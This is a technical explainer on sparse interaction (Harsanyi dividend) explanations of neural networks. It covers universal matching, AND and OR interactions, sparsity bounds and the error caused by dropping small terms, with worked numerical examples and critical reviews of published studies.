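# Error tolerance in sparse interaction explanations of neural networks

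## What is an exact interaction explanation, and why does it need so many terms?

An interaction explanation splits a neural network's output on one input into a sum of numbers, each belonging to a combination of parts of that input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sentence "He is a green hand" as an example. The parts are the words, and one number belongs to "green" and "hand" together, because the pair means a beginner and neither word does so alone. John Harsanyi introduced the arithmetic in game theory in 1963 to measure interactions between players. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has since applied it to neural networks in many papers.

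The full sum reproduces the network's output exactly, no matter which parts of the input are masked. But it can have up to 2^n terms for an input with n parts, far too many to read. Practical explanations therefore keep a few terms and accept some error, which has to be judged against the exact version.

### Masking and the number to explain

To find out what a part of the input contributes, an experimenter removes it and observes how the output changes. A network usually can't accept a missing word or image patch, so the experimenter replaces it with a baseline value. If N is the set of all n parts and T is any subset of N, the masked input x_T keeps the parts in T and replaces the rest with baseline values. There are 2^n masked inputs, ranging from the original input x_N to x_∅, which contains only baseline values.

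For each masked input, the experimenter records a single number, v(T), from the network's output. A common choice is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to that answer. A value of 0 means p = 0.5, and a value of 3 means p is about 0.95. The mathematics works equally well with other choices. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou et al., 2024) uses the log-odds of the true label for sentiment classification, the log-odds of the model's most likely next word for language models, and the raw score for the digit "3" for image classifiers.

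The experimenter also decides what counts as a part. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, use ten parts per input. For language models, they pick ten words at random from each sentence, excluding stop words. For image models, they divide an early layer's feature map into a grid and keep the ten patches that score highest on a standard importance measure. Qin and colleagues prefer whole words to tokens (the fragments a language model reads) because two models may split the same word differently.

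Every known baseline has some fault. Uniform grey or black patches form a visible pattern, so a network may respond to that pattern as well as to the missing content. Blurring an image removes fine detail but leaves the coarse shapes. For text, Qin and colleagues replace a word with the model's token for unknown words or, if there is none, its padding token, and argue that this keeps artificial signals out. That seems optimistic, because the padding token also marks the end of a text in many of the Qwen models they test, and a model may well react to one in mid-sentence. In the 2023 paper *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues start the baseline for each part of the input at that part's average value over all samples, then adjust it within a small range to make the explanation shorter. They still call the choice of an optimal baseline an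 open problem.

A different baseline gives different values of v(T), and so a different explanation. The theorem below holds for every baseline, so exactness is not evidence that a baseline is good.

### The AND interaction

Take two parts first. Part 1 alone moves the output from v(∅) to v({1}), and part 2 alone moves it from v(∅) to v({2}). If the two simply added up, the output with both in place would be v({1}) + v({2}) − v(∅). Whatever v({1,2}) has beyond that is the AND interaction of the pair:

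I({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For a larger set S, the same idea is to start from v(S) and subtract everything that smaller combinations already account for. Written out, this gives a sum with alternating signs:

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, called the order of the interaction. For the empty set, the formula gives I(∅) = v(∅), the output with every part masked. Game theorists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call it the Möbius coefficient.

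Ren and colleagues prove that interactions follow a recursive rule. The interaction of S plus one more part i equals the interaction of S when i is present minus the interaction of S when i is masked. A third-order interaction therefore measures how much the third part changes the interaction between the other two.

### Universal matching

An AND interaction counts toward the output only when every part in S is present. With only the parts in T in place, the active interactions are those of the subsets of T. Universal matching is the statement that these always add up to the network's output:

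v(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} I(S), for every T ⊆ N

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Substitute the definition of I(S) into the right-hand side:

Σ_{S ⊆ T} Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(L)

Now exchange the two sums, so that the outer one runs over L and the inner one over every S that lies between L and T:

Σ_{L ⊆ T} v(L) · Σ_{S: L ⊆ S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|S|−|L|)

Suppose that T has k more parts than L. Then there are C(k, m) sets S with exactly m more parts than L, where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from k. The inner sum becomes

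Σ_{m=0}^{k} C(k, m) · (−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k

This is 0 whenever k is at least 1. Only the L = T term remains, with a coefficient of 1, so the expression equals v(T).

The AND interaction is also the only measure that does this. If a measure J satisfies the same equation for every T, the equation for the empty set gives J(∅) = v(∅). The equation for a single part i is v({i}) = J(∅) + J({i}), which determines J({i}). When the equations are solved in order of set size, each has one unknown, J(T), because the earlier equations have already determined J for every smaller subset of T. Since I satisfies the same equations, J equals I for every set. Ren and colleagues give this argument as an induction on the size of S.

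Neither argument is specific to neural networks. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), a paper on game-theoretic explanation methods, credits the transform to a 1964 work and states it for any real-valued function of on/off variables. *Prior specification for binary Markov mesh models* (2017), a paper on statistical models, credits Hammer and Rudeanu (1968) with proving that every such function has a unique representation of this kind.

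### A worked example with three parts

The numbers in this example are invented. A network's input has three parts, and the second column lists its outputs for the eight possible ways of masking them.

| Parts in place | v | AND interaction | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 |
| {1,2} | 3 | 2 | 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 |
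| {1,3} | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 |
| {2,3} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 − 0 + 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 3.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 − 3 − 1 − 0.1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 |

Four interactions are non-zero: I({1}) = 1, I({1,2}) = 2, I({2,3}) = 0.1 and I({1,2,3}) = 0.2. Part 1 adds 1 by itself. Part 2 adds nothing alone but adds 2 when part 1 is present. Part 3 has little effect. We get I({1,2,3}) from the recursive rule. The interaction between parts 1 and 2 is 3.3 − 1 − 0.1 + 0 = 2.2 with part 3 present and 2 without it, so the difference is 0.2.

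Adding the effects of the interactions whose parts are all present recovers every output. The full input gives 1 + 2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 3.3, parts 1 and 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, and parts 2 and 3 give 0.1.

The Shapley value, a better-known method from game theory, gives each part a single score by splitting every interaction equally among the parts involved. Part 2 gets half of 2, half of 0.1 and a third of 0.2, or about 1.12. The three scores still add up to 3.3 on the full input, but they are too few to determine all eight outputs. For example, the output with part 2 alone is 0, which can't be worked out from its score of 1.12.

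### The OR interaction

Some combinations work the other way round. In the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", an example from Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to signal a bad review. The effect goes away only when both words do. For a non-empty set S, the OR interaction is

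I_OR(S) = −Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(N∖L)

where N∖L means all the parts except those in L. This is the AND formula with a minus sign in front and the roles of "present" and "masked" exchanged. To see it, treat the baseline values as the real input and the original values as the stand-ins. Putting the parts in L "in place" now means setting them to baseline, so the output is w(L) = v(N∖L). The AND interaction of w on S is exactly −I_OR(S).

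Universal matching for OR interactions then follows without a second long proof. Apply the AND theorem to w, on the set of parts that x_T masks:

v(T) = w(N∖T) = v(N) − (the sum of I_OR(S) over all non-empty S inside N∖T)

Setting T = ∅ gives v(∅) = v(N) minus the sum of all the OR interactions. Subtract the second equation from the first, and what remains is

v(T) = v(∅) + Σ_{S: S ∩ T ≠ ∅} I_OR(S)

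An OR interaction counts when at least one of its parts is present. Li and Zhang prove that this measure of OR interactions is also the only one of its type that matches the network's output on every masked input.

In the invented example, all seven OR interactions are non-zero: 3.2 for {1}, 2.3 for {2}, 0.3 for {3}, −2.2 for {1,2}, −0.2 for {1,3}, −0.3 for {2,3} and 0.2 for {1,2,3}. They reproduce the same eight outputs that four AND interactions do. For instance, when only part 1 is present, the active terms add up to 3.2 − 2.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.

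Most recent methods mix the two types. They split v(T) into two pieces, explain one with AND interactions and the other with OR interactions, and add the results. Any split gives an exact explanation, so uniqueness is lost. Chen and colleagues show this with a toy function of five on/off parts:

(1 and 2 and 3) + (2 and 3) + (3 and 4) + (4 or 5)

Three AND interactions and one OR interaction describe the outputs exactly. Six AND interactions do too, because "4 or 5" equals 4 plus 5 minus "4 and 5", so three AND interactions can replace the OR interaction. The outputs alone give no reason to prefer either description as an account of what happens inside the network.

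### Why 2^n terms

With three parts, there were eight outputs and eight interactions, four of which were zero. In general, all 2^n interactions can be non-zero. Summing any 2^n non-zero numbers according to the matching formula gives a function v with those numbers as its AND interactions. Because the AND explanation of v is unique, it has all 2^n terms.

The 2^n outputs can vary independently, so a formula needs 2^n adjustable coefficients to fit them all. Adding OR terms does not generally reduce this number. It doubles the candidate terms to roughly 2^(n+1), but there are only finitely many ways to choose fewer than 2^n of them, and each choice can match only a lower-dimensional set of functions, so almost all functions still need at least 2^n terms.

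The number of AND interactions grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts give 1,024 interactions, of which 848 involve four parts or more. Fifteen parts give 32,768, and twenty give 1,048,576. Chen and colleagues ran one of their checks on fifteen-token sentences, with every token as a part. Computing the interactions requires network outputs, so without further assumptions the number of network runs grows at the same rate. *Learning to Understand* (2024), a paper on computing the Möbius transform, makes the calculation tractable by assuming that few coefficients are non-zero and that these involve few parts.

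### How little exactness establishes

Universal matching holds for any function, including an untrained network or a table of random numbers with one entry per masked input, so we learn nothing about a trained network by checking that it passes the test. The interactions are a complete record of a model's outputs under masking, but two networks with the same masked outputs would have the same interactions even if their internal workings were quite different. The theorem therefore does not support the much larger claims sometimes drawn from it, such as Qin and colleagues' argument that, because the interactions always sum to the model's output, one can regard them as the inference patterns that make up its internal logic.

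Chen and colleagues are more careful, writing that universal matching is "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. For further evidence, they check whether different networks trained for the same task share an interaction. The other main evidence is that most interactions in trained networks are small, which has been measured and does not follow from the identity.

The identity also covers only one input, one output number, one choice of baseline values and one choice of parts. When Chen and colleagues select only some of the words in a sentence as parts, they leave the other words in place throughout, and they state that the explanation then covers only the logic among the selected words. A paraphrase of the sentence is a new input, with its own 2^n outputs and its own interactions.

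Even a change outside the selected parts can produce a different explanation. Qin and colleagues gave a language model a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs. They treated the words of the question and the options as parts, and the surrounding template as fixed background. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, the effect for "lay" and "eggs" fell only slightly, from 0.6242 to 0.6076, but the effect for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.5175 to −0.0594, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong. By the theorem, the full set of interactions is exact under either template, but neither set could have been predicted from the other.

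## Why can most of the terms usually be dropped?

In most of the trained networks that researchers have examined, a few dozen interactions are much larger than all the others. The evidence for this is mainly empirical. A theorem also relates the number of large interactions to how a network behaves under masking, but much still has to be measured.

### Effects sorted by size

Ren and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on sparse concepts, plotted the absolute values of all AND interactions for an input from largest to smallest. They did this for small networks trained on census records, television news features, handwritten digits and short sentences. Each input had 8 to 12 parts, and so 256 to 4,096 interactions. The curves drop steeply and then run close to zero. For most of the networks, about 10 to 100 interactions approximated the output.

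To measure how much a retained set Ω explains, they use the ratio

R_Ω = Σ_{S ∈ Ω} |I(S)| / (Σ_{S ∈ Ω} |I(S)| + |e(N)|)

where e(N) is the residual on the full input, meaning the network's output minus the sum of the retained effects. Three of their examples reach 99.12% (a grammar classifier), 95.80% (a sentiment classifier) and 98.11% (a digit classifier).

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The ratio uses only the full input, not the other 2^n − 1 masked inputs. It also adds up the absolute values of the retained effects. Suppose an explanation retains effects of 10 and −9 and the network's output is 2. The explanation gives 1, which is half the output, but the ratio is 19 / (19 + 1) = 95%. The paper also reports an average squared error over masked inputs, around 10^−11 for some networks, but the formula for that error sums over all the interactions, including the dropped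 ones. Universal matching guarantees that this error is zero, apart from rounding.

The number of terms needed also depends on how the network is trained and how the baseline values are chosen. Networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) needed fewer interactions to reach the same ratio than normally trained networks of the same design. On 20 television news samples, tuned baseline values usually left fewer sizeable interactions than plain averages did.

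*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows similar curves for a wider range of networks, including the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG and a network for 3D point clouds. Enlarging the image parts from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels made no clear difference. An interaction counts as salient in this paper if its size is more than 5% of the largest one's, so the salience threshold τ differs from input to input.

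### The conditions for the sparsity theorem

The main aim of that paper is to prove that salient interactions must be few. Write u(T) = v(T) − v(∅) for the change from the fully masked output, and ū(m) for the average of u(T) over all sets T with exactly m parts. The proof assumes three things:

- No interaction has an order above some limit M, where M is smaller than n.
- The average ū(m) never falls as m grows (monotonicity).
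- The average does not collapse under masking. Whenever m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) for some positive constant p.

A small p means the network tolerates missing parts well. If p = 1, the network keeps at least half of its average score when half the parts are masked. If p = 10, the condition guarantees only about a thousandth of that score.

In support of the order limit, Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that an interaction among 100 parts would vanish if any one of them were masked, and that networks rarely learn anything so fragile. They found that high-order interactions were close to zero in three language models, but they measured this after adjusting the outputs to make the interactions sparser. Monotonicity is plausible for classifiers, but it concerns only averages, so revealing a particular word can still lower the score.

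### From the conditions to a bound

The proof begins by averaging the universal matching equation over all sets T with m parts. A given set of k parts lies inside a randomly chosen set of m parts with probability C(m, k) / C(n, k), so

ū(m) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [C(m, k) / C(n, k)] · A(k)

where A(k) is the sum of all interactions of order k, signs included. Monotonicity implies that ū(m) is at least ū(0), which is 0. The no-collapse condition with m′ = 1 implies that ū(m) is at most m^p · ū(1). The averages therefore lie in a band whose width grows like m^p, and this restricts the sums A(k). The theorem states that A(k) is of order n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction to the exponent.

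A sum can be small because its terms are small or because they cancel. Let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values |I(S)| at order k, so that |η(k)| is the share of the effects that survives cancellation. The total size of the effects is then |A(k)| / |η(k)|. Each salient interaction contributes at least τ to that total, so the number R(k) of salient interactions of order k satisfies

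R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

and the right-hand side is of order ū(1) · n^(p+δ) / (τ · |η(k)|).

Halving the threshold doubles this bound. If cancellation leaves only a tenth of the total effect, the bound is ten times higher than it would be for the same sum without cancellation. The bound grows polynomially with n. For example, with p = 1.2, δ = 0 and everything else fixed, increasing the number of parts from 10 to 20 multiplies the bound by about 2.3, while the number of possible interactions rises by a factor of 1,024.

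The last step of the proof works for any list of numbers, because the number of terms of size τ or more is at most the total size divided by τ. This bound is only useful if the total is modest, which depends on p, δ and η(k). The conditions don't require any of these to be small. Ren, Gao and colleagues measured p in three language models and found values of about 0.9 to 1.5.

### Counts for ten-word inputs

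The main comparison of the bound with actual values uses the same three models. The researchers took the first 1,000 sentences of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and used ten words from each as parts, which gives 1,024 possible interactions per sentence. They set M = 9 and τ at 5% of the largest interaction. The table gives averages per sentence.

| Model | Salient interactions | Theoretical bound | Sentences that break monotonicity | Salient interactions in those sentences |
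|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 | 10.1% | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 | 15.5% | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 | 12.5% | 66 |

The bounds are six or seven times too high but still well below 1,024. Sentences that violated the monotonicity condition had more salient interactions, as expected if the condition matters. They still had far fewer than 1,024, so networks can be sparse even where the theorem does not apply. With the threshold at 10%, a small network trained on tabular data had an average of 54 salient interactions, compared with a bound of 229.

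The counts vary widely around these averages. For OPT-1.3B the standard deviation is 52 around a mean of 29, so some sentences must have had several times the average number. The choice of sentences was also favourable, because the researchers discarded those where the model predicted a word such as "the" or where seeing the ten words raised its score too little. Before counting, they let each output shift by up to 4% of the gap between v(N) and v(∅) and chose the shifts that made the interactions sparser, so the raw outputs would probably give higher counts.

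### Newer and larger models

Studies from 2026 report similar counts. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* reports that when all the AND and OR interactions for 100 samples were sorted together, typically no more than 5,000 had appreciable strength. That is about 50 per sample, of the roughly 2,000 candidates for a ten-part input. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, give a typical range of 50 to 150 interactions per input. They study fine-tuning (further training on a specialised dataset) in models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, give the same range for models including Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4.

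We can't tell from these figures whether newer models are more or less sparse than LLaMA-7B. The 2026 papers use both AND and OR interactions, with a learned split between them, while the counts of 29 to 51 cover only AND interactions. The models are also fairly small; the largest has about 14 billion parameters.

Two 2026 findings bear on the theorem. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same prompt and found many interactions that only one model had, which largely cancelled each other. Heavy cancellation within an order makes η(k) small, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues found that the early steps of fine-tuning removed many mutually cancelling interactions, and that further training gradually introduced new ones. Together with the effect of adversarial training, this counts against the claim by Ren, Gao and colleagues that the essential cause of sparsity is the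 task, since the training matters as well.

All of this work comes from Quanshi Zhang's group. Independent support comes from *Learning to Understand*, by researchers at two University of California campuses. They examined a tree-based model for diagnosing breast cancer and two versions of the language model BERT, one for judging sentiment and one for answering multiple-choice questions. Each input had about 20 parts, few enough to compute the full set of interactions. The researchers measured fit by

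R² = 1 − Σ_T (error on x_T)² / Σ_T v(T)²

with both sums running over every masked input. This is a better test than a ratio on the full input alone. In all three cases a few thousand interactions brought R² close to 1, and interactions of low order were enough in nearly all cases.

A few thousand is less than 1% of the roughly one million possible interactions, so the networks are sparse in the mathematical sense. But nobody can read an explanation with thousands of terms. The number of parts doubled, and the count seems to have grown by much more than the factor of two or three that a p between 0.9 and 1.5 would suggest. The comparison is rough because the models and criteria differ, but it is a reason not to expect 50 terms to suffice for longer inputs.

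### Where sparsity fails

Ren, Gao and colleagues list several kinds of functions whose interactions are not sparse. Besides random noise in the output, the main ones are parity, periodic functions and large OR relations. The calculations below are worked examples, not measurements.

For parity, let v(T) be 1 when an odd number of parts is in place and −1 when the number is even. With three parts, the interactions are:

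| Order | v | AND interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 |

The signs in the formula for I(S) alternate in step with the function's outputs, so the terms don't cancel, and the size of the interactions doubles with each order. With ten parts, all 1,024 interactions are non-zero, and the largest in magnitude is −1,024, although the function only outputs 1 or −1. A threshold of 5% of the largest magnitude would keep 386 interactions and drop others with magnitudes as large as 32.

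Parity breaks monotonicity because the average output rises and falls as more parts of the input are revealed. The researchers trained a small network to judge whether ten-digit binary sequences contain an odd number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences, and the measured p was between 9.9 and 19.7, about ten times the values for the language models.

The periodic example is v(T) = sin(Σ_{i ∈ T} x_i), where each visible part i adds an angle x_i. If every part adds the same angle x, the size of an order-k interaction is at most (2 sin(x/2))^k. When x is 90 degrees, the interactions of the first three orders are 1, −2 and 2, and the interaction among all ten parts is −32. When x is below 60 degrees, the bound shrinks as the order rises. High-order interactions can therefore become large when single parts move a periodic function through a large fraction of its cycle.

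Large OR relations are the most realistic of these cases. For example, a network may recognise sky from any one of many blue patches. If v(T) is 1 when at least one of m patches is visible and 0 otherwise, every non-empty set of those patches has an AND interaction of 1 or −1. Ten patches therefore give 1,023 AND interactions of equal magnitude, although a single OR interaction could describe the same relation. The researchers propose treating such a relation as a single concept and removing it before computing the remaining interactions. Methods that combine AND and OR terms can do this.

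An OR relation breaks the theorem's order limit only if it involves more than M parts. Ren, Gao and colleagues give this limit as the reason that large OR relations fall outside the theorem, but some large ones satisfy it. One example is an OR over nine of ten parts, with M = 9 as in the language-model tests. It has no interaction of order 10, so the order limit holds. The averages are ū(1) = 0.9 and ū(m) = 1 for every larger m, so monotonicity holds too, and the no-collapse condition holds with p = 0.16. Within each order, all the non-zero interactions have the same sign, so they do not cancel. Yet 511 of the 1,024 interactions are equally large.

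The theorem still holds in this example because it allows δ to be large. The order-4 interactions sum to −126, which is 140 times ū(1), so δ is about 2. The proof caps δ, but the cap depends on a weighted sum over the orders, and the proof shows only that this sum is not zero. When the sum is close to zero, the cap is high. A low limit on the order would be a much stronger condition. With M = 3, for instance, ten parts have at most 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 interactions for any network.

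### What a count of salient terms leaves out

The theorem bounds the number of interactions that reach the threshold, but not the sum of those below it. Researchers often infer from the small number of salient terms that those terms reproduce the output, but this also requires the sum of the remaining terms to be negligible.

Ren, Gao and colleagues try to close this gap with an informal argument. An interaction of order k involves k parts of the input and is a signed sum of 2^k outputs. They argue that this sum is zero if the network has learned no relation among exactly those parts, and considerable if it has. In their view, a tiny non-zero interaction would require an implausibly elaborate network, although they do not rule out a few such cases.

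This seems wrong for smooth functions. In the sine example, ten parts each add 0.1 radians. The single-part interactions are about 0.1, while each pair and each triple has an interaction of about −0.001. Every interaction above order 1 is non-zero but below 5% of the largest. An explanation that keeps only the ten salient terms gives 0.998 for the full input, but the true output is sin(1) = 0.841. The other 1,013 terms look negligible individually, but dropping them all causes an error of about 19%.

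## How much error does dropping interactions cause?

On any masked input, the error of a sparse explanation equals the sum of the dropped interactions whose parts are all present. This identity holds for every network, but it doesn't bound the error. Many small terms can add up to a large error, or positive and negative terms can nearly cancel. The overall error also depends on which masked inputs one examines and how one summarises their errors, so the same explanation can score very differently on two standard measures.

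### The residual

A sparse explanation predicts the output on x_T by adding the retained interactions inside T. By universal matching, the true output is the sum of all the interactions inside T. The difference is the residual:

e(T) = v(T) − Σ_{S ⊆ T, S ∈ Ω} I(S) = Σ_{S ⊆ T, S ∉ Ω} I(S)

The explanation normally retains I(∅) = v(∅) as a constant, which makes it exact when every part is masked.

In the invented three-part example, suppose the explanation keeps only I({1}) = 1 and I({1,2}) = 2, and drops I({2,3}) = 0.1 and I({1,2,3}) = 0.2.

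| Parts in place | Network output | Sparse explanation | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| {1,2,3} | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The explanation is exact on six of the eight masked inputs. The error is largest on the full input, where both dropped terms are active.

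If the explanation also uses OR interactions, the residual gains a second sum:

e(T) = Σ_{dropped AND terms, S ⊆ T} I(S) + Σ_{dropped OR terms, S ∩ T ≠ ∅} I_OR(S)

Dropping an OR term affects many more masked inputs than dropping an AND term. If an input has ten parts, an AND interaction among all ten is active only on the full input, while an OR interaction among all ten is active on every masked input except the one with all ten parts masked.

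### The worst case

Suppose that every dropped interaction is smaller than the salience threshold τ. A sum is never larger in size than the sum of the sizes of its terms, so

|e(T)| ≤ τ · (number of dropped subsets of T)

An input with ten parts has 1,024 AND interactions. If an explanation keeps 50 of them, it drops 974. When τ is 5% of the largest effect, the error on the full input can be at most about 49 times the largest effect (974 × 0.05).

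Some functions come arbitrarily close to this bound. Any list of 1,024 numbers is the set of AND interactions of some function, so some function has 974 dropped terms that are all positive and just below τ. Its full output would be dozens of times larger than any single effect.

The bound is much tighter when few parts are unmasked. A masked input that keeps three of the ten parts has at most eight active interactions, so its error is at most 0.4 times the largest effect. With five parts unmasked, the error is at most 1.6 times the largest effect. The bound on the full input is much looser for longer inputs, reaching about 52,000 times the largest effect with 20 parts and 50 retained terms. Mixed explanations have roughly twice as many candidate terms, which raises the bound for the full ten-part input from 49 to about 100 times the largest effect.

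Lowering the threshold τ doesn't easily solve this. With 974 terms dropped, τ would have to be about 0.005% of the largest effect to guarantee an error of at most 5% of that effect. Summing the actual sizes of the dropped terms gives a better bound, because most of them are usually far below τ. If their average size were 0.2% of the largest effect, the bound would be 1.9 times that effect, which is much less than 49 times but still too large for a useful guarantee.

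Having few salient interactions doesn't establish that they approximate the network's output on every masked input, though Chen and colleagues present this as a corollary of the sparsity theorem. The worst case shows how large the approximation error can be.

### Why the error is usually smaller

Cancellation is common because the interaction formula has alternating signs. Suppose the output on the fully masked input rises by a small amount δ and no other output changes. Each interaction I(S) then rises by δ if S has an even number of parts and falls by δ if the number is odd. With ten parts, 512 interactions rise and 512 fall. On every other masked input, the changes in the active interactions add up to zero because the output has not changed.

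If a sparse explanation retains 50 terms of this balanced set and drops the other 974, the total of the retained terms can change by at most 50δ. The total of the dropped terms changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The error on the full input therefore changes by at most 50δ, even though each of the dropped terms has changed by δ. An irregularity in one output can produce hundreds of non-zero interactions and add little to the residual.

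The error would also be smaller if the dropped terms had independent random signs, because they would partly cancel. With random signs and all 974 dropped terms exactly at the threshold, the typical error on the full input would be √974 × 0.05, or about 1.6 times the largest effect. Most real dropped terms are much smaller than the threshold, so their typical error would be even lower.

But the signs need not be random. In the earlier sine example, ten parts each add 0.1 radians and the explanation keeps only the ten single-part terms. The sizes of the 1,013 dropped terms add up to about 0.170, and the residual is −0.157, which is 92% of that total in size. Random signs would have left a typical error of about 0.013. The dropped pairs and triples are all negative because together they describe the flattening of the sine curve. Dropped terms are likely to share a sign whenever they represent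 a smooth trend such as saturation, where each additional piece of evidence adds a little less.

Measurements confirm that cancellation can be heavy, at least among large interactions. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) tested four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them specialised in law, on legal cases. The study used ten phrases from each case as parts and extracted the salient AND and OR interactions behind the judgment. Comparing the net sums of the effects with the sum of their sizes showed that roughly 60% or more of the total cancelled out. This result covers only the retained terms on the full input, so we can't infer from it how far the dropped terms cancel. It also makes some of the ratios below harder to trust.

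Dropped effects can cancel on one masked input but not on another. Suppose an explanation drops an effect of 0.3 on {1,2} and an effect of −0.3 on {3,4}. The error is zero on the full input, but it is 0.3 when parts 1 and 2 are in place and part 3 is masked. The explanation is wrong on three-eighths of all masked inputs.

### The average error over random masks

Researchers often average the squared error over all 2^n masked versions of an input with n parts. This average equals the expected squared error when a fair coin toss decides whether to mask each part. Any given k parts are then all left unmasked with probability 1/2^k.

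Take a single dropped AND interaction of order k and size c. It causes an error of c when all k parts are in place and no error otherwise. Its mean squared error is therefore

c² / 2^k

This formula gives high-order terms little weight. Dropping an interaction of order 10 and size 10 causes a mean squared error of 100/1,024, or about 0.1. If the input has ten parts, the error is 10 on the full input and zero on the other 1,023 masked inputs. An order-10 term must be about 23 times as large as a single-part term to cause the same mean squared error when dropped.

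For several dropped terms, square the residual and take the average of each product. The product of I(S) and I(S′) counts only when all the parts in both sets are in place, which has probability 2^(−|S ∪ S′|). This gives

mean of e(T)² = Σ_{S ∉ Ω} Σ_{S′ ∉ Ω} I(S) · I(S′) · 2^(−|S ∪ S′|)

The terms with S = S′ are the errors from dropping each interaction alone, c²/2^k. The other terms come from pairs of different interactions, and each pair appears twice. In the three-part example, the individual errors are 0.1²/4 = 0.0025 and 0.2²/8 = 0.005. The pair adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 / 8 = 0.005. The total is 0.0125, which matches the average computed directly from the table, (0.1² + 0.3²)/8.

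The terms for pairs of dropped effects can matter as much as the terms for individual effects. If an explanation drops an effect of 1 on {1} and an effect of 1 on {1,2}, the mean squared error is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.25, where the last term comes from the pair. Changing the sign of the second effect reduces the error to 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25. Adding only the individual terms would give 0.75 in both cases.

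An OR interaction of order k is active unless all of its parts are masked, so dropping it causes an average squared error of c² · (1 − 2^(−k)). For an OR term of order 10 and size 10, that is 99.9, about a thousand times the average squared error from dropping an AND term of the same order and size. On the full input, dropping either term causes an error of 10. Adjusting the constant in the explanation after dropping the OR term could remove most of its average squared error.

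A low average error only weakly limits the largest error. The squared error on one masked input can't exceed the sum of squared errors over all 2^n masked inputs, so the largest error is at most √(2^n) times the root mean squared error. That factor is 32 for ten parts and 1,024 for twenty. Dropping the interaction among all n parts reaches this limit exactly.

The coin-toss average also puts little weight on inputs close to the original. With ten parts, about two thirds of the masked inputs keep four, five or six parts. With twenty parts, only 211 of about a million masked inputs keep 18 or more. If each part instead stays in place with probability 0.9, dropping an AND term of size c and order k causes an average squared error of c² · 0.9^k. For the order-10 term of size 10, that is about 35 instead of 0.1. Neither choice of masks is correct in general. Fair coins may be preferable for learning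 how the network handles fragments, but anyone who cares about the actual input needs masks close to it.

### Choosing terms by average error

The discount affects which terms an explanation retains, as well as how good it looks. Ren and colleagues remove interactions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the smallest squared error over all masked inputs. They do not refit the remaining terms.

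Consider an invented function with ten parts. Each part adds 1 to the output, and all ten together trigger a further effect of −10, so the full output is 0. Deleting a single-part term adds 0.5 to the average squared error, but deleting the order-10 term adds only about 0.1. A rule that minimises this error therefore deletes the order-10 term first, even though it has the largest effect. The remaining explanation predicts 10 for the full input instead of 0.

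A salience threshold would have kept the effect of −10. Ren and colleagues describe the terms they remove as noisy, with negligible effects, so they presumably did not intend deletions like this, but the squared-error criterion alone doesn't prevent them. A threshold can cause the opposite mistake by dropping a moderate single-part effect that changes the output on half of all masked inputs.

### How the measures compare

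Four kinds of measure are in use or follow directly from the residual:

- The largest error is the maximum of |e(T)| over all masked inputs. It gives a guarantee for each of them, but a single unusual mask can determine its value.
- The mean squared error averages over masks. R² compares the squared error with the size or variation of the network's outputs.
- A curve of matching errors shows |e(T)| for each masked input. It retains the most information, although a reader can easily overlook one bad point among thousands.
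- The explained ratio R_Ω uses only the full input. It compares the error there with the total size of the retained effects.

The earlier R² formula from *Learning to Understand* squares the outputs directly, while the version in the paper's appendix subtracts their mean first. The two agree when the outputs average zero, which the researchers say they generally arrange. When the average is far from zero, predicting a constant is enough to raise R² in the uncentred version.

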